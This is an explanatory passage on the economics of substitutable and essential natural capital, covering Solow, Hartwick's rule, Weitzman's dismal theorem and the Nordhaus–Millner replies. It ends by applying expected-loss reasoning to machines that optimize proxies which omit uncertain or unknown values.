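Unlike a forest, which can yield timber every year, an oil stock is finite, and each barrel can be burned only once. If production needs some oil every year, the economy has to get by on smaller and smaller amounts, and the elasticity of substitution determines whether it can.

**Above 1**, the economy can eventually do without the resource, because machines can produce output alone.

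If the elasticity is **below 1**, total output over all time is finite. With the formula for an elasticity of 0.5, each unit of the resource yields less than 2 units of output, so a stock of 5 units yields less than 10 in total. Output must therefore approach zero. Solow compares such an economy to "a watch that can be wound only once" and says that sustainability is impossible by assumption. Technical progress can remove the limit, but only if it raises the output from each unit of the resource without end.

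When the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource is exactly 1, Solow's *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (working paper 1973, article 1974) shows that consumption can stay constant forever if capital's share of output is larger than the resource's.

For example, let annual output be K^0.3 × R^0.1, where K is capital and R is the amount of the resource used that year. Capital's share of output is 30%, the resource's is 10%, and a constant workforce supplies the rest. The economy starts with one unit of capital and uses one unit of the resource a year, so its output is 1. It follows Hartwick's rule by investing the resource's share, 0.1, and consuming the other 0.9.

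After ten years, the economy has two units of capital, and an eighth of a unit of the resource is enough to keep output at 1. After thirty years, it has four units of capital and needs only a sixty-fourth of a unit. Resource use falls so fast that the total used over all future time is 5 units. A stock that would last five years at the initial rate therefore supports the same consumption forever.

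If each share is 10% instead, doubling capital only halves the resource needed. The same 5 units run out after about six and a half years, and any larger stock also runs out eventually.

Hartwick's rule therefore can't make an economy sustainable unless substitution is already easy enough. Solow's result also assumes that machines don't wear out. If a fixed percentage of them wears out each year, constant consumption is impossible at an elasticity of 1 without technical progress.

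### Essential inputs and unlimited loss

As with food, losing an essential resource doesn't always cause unlimited loss. The loss is unlimited only if utility also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an economy has one unit of manufactured capital and an initial output of 1, and people consume whatever it produces. It then loses all its natural capital.

| Elasticity | Output without nature | Loss if utility is √output | Loss if utility is ln(output) |
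|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |

In the top row, even logarithmic utility gives a finite loss, because machines still produce a quarter of the original output.

The elasticity also affects how quickly an unlimited loss builds up. With logarithmic utility and a millionth of a unit of nature left, the loss is 6.9 at an elasticity of 1 and 13.1 at an elasticity of 0.5.

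People also value some natural capital directly. A beautiful coast may add little to output, but losing it may still make people worse off. Economists therefore need to estimate substitution in both production and utility.

### Estimates from what people would pay

The largest recent estimate for utility comes from surveys that ask people how much they would pay for environmental improvements. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) uses 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies in 74 countries. The surveys covered services such as clean air, flood protection and recreation, but not food or timber.

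Their method uses the fact that people who find nature hard to replace will pay much more for it as they get richer. If the elasticity of substitution is constant, the percentage rise in willingness to pay for each 1% rise in income equals 1 divided by that elasticity. Drupp and colleagues found that willingness to pay rose by 0.59% for each 1% rise in income, which implies an elasticity of 1.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.38 to 2.22. On average, people treat these services and ordinary goods as fairly good substitutes.

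The elasticity varies widely by region and income. The same calculation gives about 3.6 for studies in Asia and 1.2 for studies in Europe. For the quarter of the sample with the highest incomes, it gives about 0.5, although the uncertainty range includes values slightly above 1. If that pattern is real, nature will become harder to replace as the world gets richer.

An elasticity of 1.70 can't hold as these services fall to zero. If it did, then with equal weights and starting with one unit of each, 5.4 times as many ordinary goods would fully compensate people for losing all the services. But no quantity of goods would make up for having no breathable air. The surveys mostly concern small local projects, and where a study offered several sizes of improvement, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest, so their estimate is better evidence about modest changes than about collapse.

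They also consider a minimum level of ecosystem services that people need, like the subsistence levels in Stone–Geary utility. In their data, ecosystem services declined by about 1% a year between 1993 and 2016, while GDP per person grew by 1.8%. With no minimum, these trends raise the value of ecosystem services relative to ordinary goods by about 1.7% a year. Their formula gives 2.3% if the minimum is half the present level of services, and 7% if it is nine tenths. The surveys didn't measure this minimum, so the same survey result is compatible with either a slow or a very fast rise in the relative value of ecosystem services.

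### Estimates from production

Cohen and colleagues reviewed estimates of substitution in production, most of which concern energy and materials. A common measure, the Morishima elasticity, is the percentage by which firms increase their capital per unit of energy when the price of energy rises by 1%. The estimates for capital and energy range from slightly below zero to 3.78.

Markandya and Pedroso-Galinato, in *How Substitutable Is Natural Capital?*, tried to cover more of nature by comparing countries. According to Cohen and colleagues' table, their data from 67 countries gave an elasticity of 1.14 between land and a combination of physical and human capital, which is above the critical value of 1. The elasticity between energy and the same combination was 0.48, well below 1.

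Cohen and colleagues consider most of these estimates unreliable. National data can't distinguish factories that save energy from customers who switch to products that need less of it. Large economies also affect the prices they pay, so it is hard to tell whether prices changed resource use or the other way round. Elasticities also change over time. In the study Cohen and colleagues found most robust, which covered Canadian metal and cement producers, some tripled between the 1960s and the early 2000s. That study's estimates for capital and energy were all below 0.7.

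An elasticity below 1 for energy doesn't show that any particular natural resource is essential, because a factory that can't do without electricity can get it from wind instead of coal. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of 26 countries that found clean and dirty energy fairly easy to substitute for each other.

They also examined how industries have adapted. Energy use per unit of industrial output has fallen by about 1% to 1.5% a year, but growing output raised industry's total energy demand by 79% between 1973 and 2014. Farm yields in many rich regions are already high, and water shortages limit further gains. They conclude that substitution is probably low to moderate in both industry and farming. This evidence is less direct than an elasticity, since growing demand can cancel savings even when substitution is easy.

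### Why present conditions reveal so little

Data from ordinary conditions might not show whether natural capital is essential, just as they might not show how utility behaves near zero. In the next table, manufactured capital stays at one unit while natural capital falls.

| Nature remaining | Output, elasticity 2 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.947 |
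| 25% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When 90% of nature remains, the three economies produce amounts too similar to distinguish with realistic statistics. Prices would be more informative, because a unit of nature would be worth 5% more than a unit of machines with an elasticity of 2, and 23% more with an elasticity of 0.5. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, much of nature has no price, or a price that doesn't reflect its scarcity, because nobody owns the atmosphere or the open ocean. Firms have therefore rarely had to cope when these things are seriously scarce, and economists have rarely been able to observe how they would.

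Tipping points make this worse. A fishery can decline slowly for years and then collapse, so a smooth curve that fits the slow decline may be completely wrong after the collapse. Cohen and colleagues note that a cook can choose how much of the fish in a fishcake to replace with breadcrumbs, but only while the fish species still exists.

Ekins and colleagues argue that this uncertainty favors starting from strong sustainability. If statisticians add all capital together from the start, they can show whether the total has fallen but not whether adding it together was justified. If they record natural capital separately, they can still combine it with other capital where substitution proves possible. This is a good argument for keeping separate records but a weaker one for preserving everything in them, because preservation means giving up other things and the records don't show which losses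 people could have made up for with other capital.

In *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, a chapter of a book-length survey of the dispute, Neumayer (2025) concludes that neither side can prove its case, because both rely on beliefs about future technology and substitution that nobody can test now. Neumayer also argues that growth doesn't automatically improve or ruin the environment, since its effect depends heavily on policy.

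### GDP as an incomplete target

GDP (gross domestic product) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Solow considers it adequate for studying employment or demand, but incomplete as a measure of how well an economy serves its people. One reason is that GDP does not subtract the wear on machines and buildings. National statisticians already subtract this wear to calculate net product, but they have traditionally not subtracted the depletion of natural resources or damage to the environment.

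Suppose a country has a GDP of 100, of which it consumes 85 and invests 15. Its machines lose 10 in value, and it extracts oil with a rent of 15. Subtracting only the machines' lost value gives the ordinary net product of 90, so consumption of 85 looks sustainable. Solow recommends subtracting the oil rent too, which gives 75. The country is consuming 10 more than it can sustain, because its investment of 15 replaces only part of the 25 in capital it has used up.

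A government that maximizes this year's GDP gains by emptying its oil fields faster, and the correction also removes that incentive. If the country extracts enough extra oil to earn another 15 in rent, GDP rises by 15, but the corrected net product stays the same because the charge for depletion rises by 15 too.

GDP counts some of what nature provides, such as fish and timber that people sell. A government that cared about GDP over the next fifty years would therefore have a reason to protect fisheries and soil. That reason is much weaker for species and landscapes that earn nobody any money. The decline in ecosystem services since 1993 fits this pattern but doesn't prove that pursuing GDP caused it. Governments have other aims, and the rates of decline varied widely. The measure of wild animal populations fell by 2.8% a year, and forest area by 0.1%.

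### Correcting the accounts

Most proposed corrections measure wealth as well as income. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues describe an economy's "productive base", which includes its manufactured, human and natural capital along with its knowledge and institutions. The Dasgupta Review, a 2021 report for the British Treasury on the economics of biodiversity, recommends judging economies by their inclusive wealth, the total value of the three kinds of capital at prices that reflect their contribution to well-being. It cites estimates that between 1992 and 2014, manufactured capital per person doubled worldwide and human capital per person rose by about 13%, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%.

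Official standards have moved in the same direction. In 2021, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a framework for ecosystem accounts, which record the extent and condition of ecosystems and the services they provide. The 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. The change lowers net domestic product but leaves GDP unchanged, so it helps only if governments and the press look at the net figure.

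The World Bank's 2021 wealth accounts include some services of forests besides timber, and assume that the value of these services per hectare, adjusted for inflation, stays constant for a hundred years. Drupp and colleagues show that if this value instead rises as incomes grow and forests shrink, the World Bank should increase its figure for these services by about 40%, with a range from 20% to 65%. The increase would be 72% with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and about 280% with an elasticity of 0.5. The accounts therefore depend heavily on this elasticity, which is the number economists find hardest to estimate.

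Adding up wealth at fixed prices can also hide a serious loss. In the equal-weight economy, the two kinds of capital start with the same price, so total wealth at those prices stays at 2 if nature falls to 0.25 and manufactured capital rises to 1.75. Output, however, falls from 1 to 0.83 with an elasticity of 2, to 0.66 with an elasticity of 1, and to 0.44 with an elasticity of 0.5. Updating the prices would reveal more of the loss, but that requires knowing the elasticity.

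In *Conclusions* (2025), the survey's final chapter, Neumayer recommends measuring each critical form of natural capital separately instead of using a single total. In this example, a separate measure would show that nature had fallen by three quarters, whatever the elasticity. People would still have to decide which forms are critical and how much they would give up to preserve them.

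## Expected loss when it is uncertain whether an omitted value is essential

People often can't tell whether something a proxy omits is essential or replaceable, and the dispute over natural capital suggests that they may stay uncertain for a long time. They can still calculate an expected loss. If p is the probability that the omitted value is essential, then

expected loss = p × (loss if it is essential) + (1 − p) × (loss if it is replaceable).

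Suppose omitting the value would lower people's utility by 100 units if it is essential and by 2 if it is replaceable. If the probability p that it is essential is 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9 units, and almost three quarters of that comes from the unlikely case where the value is essential.

If omitting an essential value causes infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite whenever the probability p that the value is essential is above zero, regardless of the loss if it is not essential. The economics of climate change has a well-known result of this kind.

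### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people today should give up to provide one guaranteed extra unit about two centuries from now. The answer depends on the marginal utility of that unit, averaged over possible futures. If people in the future have very little, the extra unit is worth a great deal to them.

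Weitzman mostly uses utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, and sets the coefficient h to 2 in the numerical examples. The uncertain quantity is the logarithm of future consumption. Each time this logarithm falls by 1, consumption falls by 63% and, when h is 2, marginal utility rises by a factor of 7.4.

Average marginal utility is finite only if the probability of such falls declines fast enough. It does if the logarithm follows a normal distribution with a known spread. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, few of which come from disasters, so they must allow for it being larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability of an extreme outcome declines only as a power of its size. Suppose the probability density falls with the eleventh power of the distance from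 the center of the distribution. Going from 100 to 101 units below the center then lowers the density by only about 10%, while marginal utility still rises by a factor of 7.4. Average marginal utility therefore has no limit. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman adds a level of consumption below which people die, and infers it from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. This level is about 1% of present consumption if a life is worth 100 times a person's annual consumption, and about 0.1% if the survival of civilization is worth 1,000 times annual consumption per person. Strictly, the dismal theorem is that the amount people should give up grows without limit as this level approaches zero.

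### Replies to the theorem

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and fail in a wide range of situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives a simplified version that requires both a fat enough tail and a utility function that falls without limit. In the earlier example, where y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of ln y is finite. With h = 2, however, utility is −1/y and its average is minus infinity. If small amounts are less likely, with a probability density of 2y, the average of −1/y is −2.

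Nordhaus looked for fat tails in the output of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of country-years, but the frequency of falls dropped so quickly with their size that, by Nordhaus's estimate, the theorem would hold only if h were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. However, no country in the data lost all its output, so the data provide little evidence about the most extreme losses.

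The shape of the tail matters less for an incomplete objective, because optimizing the proxy makes the extreme outcome likely. Millner (2013) points out in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that if h is 1 or more, any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected utility minus infinity. The important replies are therefore those about utility.

Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it is 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

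Millner considers this the strongest kind of objection to the theorem. One way to remove the infinity is to add a constant to consumption, as in the earlier function ln(1 + y). In one of Millner's fat-tailed examples, raising the constant from 0.001 to 1 cuts the amount of present consumption people should give up for a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million.

Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that removing the infinity leaves a very large number that depends on exactly how one removes it. To test this on the ten-unit example, the next table shows how much a 1% chance that y is essential adds to the expected loss for two utility functions.

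| y remaining | ln x + ln y | −1/x − 1/y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 10 |
| a millionth | 0.15 | 10,000 |

Weitzman's point holds for the last column, where h is 2. Each tenfold cut in the smallest possible amount of y multiplies the expected loss by ten, so the result depends largely on the minimum assumed. This assumption matters far less with logarithmic utility.

Millner also cites a theorem that, with bounded utility, outcomes with small enough probabilities never change which of two policies is better, but how small depends on the bound. If the worst outcome is a million times as bad as taking a precaution against it, a one-in-100,000 chance of that outcome still justifies the precaution.

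When there are infinitely many hypotheses, the expected loss can be infinite even if the loss under each one is finite. Millner shows this for a society whose members disagree. Suppose each person's utility is −(0.1 + c)^(−φ), where c is consumption and φ measures how much the person fears having very little. At zero consumption, utility is −10 for someone with a φ of 1 and −1,000 for someone with a φ of 3. If φ follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, people with a high φ are rare, but when consumption is low enough, utility falls with φ faster than the number of people does. Average utility is then minus infinity whenever consumption is below about 0.27. The same holds for the expected utility of one person who is unsure which φ is right. If φ has an upper limit, both are finite.

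### Twenty omissions

Proxies usually omit more than one value. If each of 20 omitted values has an independent 5% chance of being essential, the chance that at least one is essential is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Values omitted | Chance that at least one is essential, p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

With p at 5%, adding 10 of the 20 values to the proxy would lower the chance only from 64% to 40%. To get it below 10%, a designer could leave out at most two.

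These figures are correct if the values are independent of one another, but the same facts about human psychology might make many of them essential or replaceable together. If either all 20 are essential or all 20 are replaceable, the chance that at least one is essential is only 5%. If instead people know that exactly one of the 20 is essential but not which one, each still has a 5% chance of being essential, and the chance that at least one is essential is 100%.

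Uncertainty about p also creates a correlation. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 10%, and is the same for all 20 values. For a single omission, this is equivalent to a p of 5%. For 20 omissions, the chance that at least one is essential is 44%, compared with 64% if p is known to be 5%.

Correlation between whether different omitted values are essential affects the expected loss only if the losses are not additive. Suppose 20 values are omitted, each with a 5% chance of being essential, and omitting one or more essential values causes a total loss of 100. The expected loss is about 64 if the probabilities are independent and 5 if either all the values are essential or none are. If each essential value instead adds a separate loss of 5, the expected loss is 20 × 5% × 5 = 5, whatever the correlation.

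### Comparing utilities across hypotheses

These averages require utility to be measured in the same unit under each hypothesis. Suppose true utility is ln x + ln y if y is essential and ln x if y is worthless. If the probability p that y is essential is 0.01, expected utility is ln x + 0.01 ln y, and the best plan reserves about 0.1 units of the 10 available for y. Multiplying ln x + ln y by 100 would not change the choices of someone certain that y is essential, but it would raise the best reserve for someone uncertain to about 3.3 units.

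The same problem arises in comparing the utilities of different people, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains. One family of solutions rescales each function according to its values across all the possible outcomes:

- **Range:** the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- **Max–mean:** the average outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes this method along with the first.
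- **Variance:** every function gets the same variance. *Statistical normalization methods* favors this one, on the grounds that it most plausibly gives each person or theory an equal say.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. If y is essential, one is a disaster worth 0 and the other 99 are worth 1. If y is replaceable, 50 are worth 0 and 50 are worth 1. People must choose between outcome A, which is worth 0 if y is essential and 1 if y is replaceable, and outcome B, which is worth 1 if y is essential and 0 if y is replaceable.

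| Method | Choose the outcome that protects y if p is above |
|---|---|
| Range | 50% |
| Variance | 17% |
| Max–mean | 2% |

If y is essential, almost all outcomes are equally good, so the variance is small and the average outcome is close to the best one. The last two methods therefore magnify the loss from the one disastrous outcome.

The results also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we count 100 more outcomes, all worth 1 if y is essential and divided evenly between 0 and 1 if it is replaceable. The variance threshold falls from 17% to 12%, although the choice is the same. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, which also favors variance, discusses whether to count only the options in the present decision or those in all possible decisions.

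The range method is undefined for ln x + ln y if y can approach zero, because there is no worst outcome. Where the method is defined, it caps every loss at 1, which settles the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus by assumption.

When the hypotheses disagree only about y, a simpler solution is to give x the same value under each, as ln x + p ln y does. This is reasonable for a good such as scenery, which people can enjoy separately from other things. It is less reasonable if x is worth little without y, because the value of x then depends on which hypothesis is true.

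### An optimizer that shares the uncertainty

If the designers include p in the machine's objective, the machine may protect y even if no one knows whether y is essential. The table shows how many of the 10 units it reserves for y under three objectives.

| p | ln x + p ln y | √x + p√y | x + py |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

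With linear utility, the machine reserves nothing unless p reaches 100%. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that committing entirely to one option like this can be right. ("Goodharting" refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In one example, a robot earns a reward for every turn it spends in the correct one of two squares, and it thinks the left square is slightly more likely to be correct. The best plan is to go left and stay there, because alternating would waste turns moving between the squares. A person who cared about only one square would also prefer this plan to alternating, if there were an even chance that the robot thought that square the likelier one.

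If each further turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot should instead keep returning to both squares forever. Armstrong suggests that people fear single-minded optimization partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns.

However, diminishing returns alone may give the omitted value very little protection, as in Armstrong's mixtures of pleasure and preferences. With square-root utility and p at 1%, the machine reserves only a thousandth of a unit for that value.

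In the logarithmic column, the marginal utility of y is unlimited at zero, yet the machine reserves only a tenth of a unit when p is 1%. This resembles another objection to the dismal theorem. According to Millner, several economists argued that Weitzman's infinite price applies only to the first small amount of consumption that people set aside, so it is a reason to set some aside but not to give up everything.

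Millner replies that this argument assumes that whatever people set aside is certain to reach the future. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that a fire or theft will leave no y, every plan has an expected logarithmic utility of minus infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one reserve over another.

### The price of insurance

Reserving some y protects people if y turns out to be essential, but it leaves them with less x. The next table shows each loss relative to the best plan for someone who knew whether y was essential. Utility is ln x + ln y if y is essential and ln x if y is worthless.

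| Units reserved for y | Loss if y is worthless | Loss if y is essential | Expected loss, p = 1% | Expected loss, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 7.82 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.23 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Reserving one unit in ten for y lowers utility by ln 10 − ln 9 = 0.105 if y proves worthless. This loss is the same for any budget if a tenth of it is reserved. Reserving one unit gives higher expected utility than leaving only a thousandth of a unit if p is above about 1.5%. If p is only 1%, reserving a tenth of a unit is better than either.

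Protecting many uncertain values can take a large share of the available resources. Suppose there are 20 such values, each with a 5% probability p of being essential, and the machine maximizes ln x plus 0.05 times the logarithm of each. It gives each value a quarter of a unit, or 5 units in total. If all 20 prove worthless, people have half the x they could have had, and their utility is lower by 0.69.

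People could avoid this cost by waiting to learn which values are essential, but only if they learn in time and can still restore what they have lost. Weitzman makes this argument about carbon dioxide. About 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000, so cutting emissions after a disaster becomes visible would do little to reverse it quickly.

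### Values nobody has thought of

If nobody has thought of a value, it doesn't appear in the machine's objective. Its p is in effect zero, so the machine reserves no resources for it, even if people would recognize it as essential as soon as they lost it. Armstrong says the most important problem in this area is probably that the ideal goal is missing from the machine's list of candidates. Even if the ideal goal is on the list, it may get too low a probability, because learning methods often favor simple goals and human values are complicated. Neth makes the related point that when a machine must do well on several proxies at once, all of them can miss the same thing if nobody can measure it.

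People's distrust of a proxy contains some information. *All I know is Goodhart* gives the example of a proxy that counts pieces of metal when people want nails. A machine might assign equal probability to the opposite error, in which the true goal is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. The average of these two goals is the number of pieces, so the machine should maximize its proxy. But people who worry about the proxy don't find the second goal plausible, and a machine given this information would have a reason to make nails, provided its candidate goals include them.

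A more general precaution is to leave some resources uncommitted. Keeping one unit in ten unspent causes the same loss of 0.105 and requires no list of values, but it protects only what people can later buy or rebuild.

To protect unknown things that already exist, people have to keep the machine away from part of the world. A nature reserve protects insects inside it that no biologist has described, but it gives much less protection to things that depend on conditions outside it, such as a stable climate.
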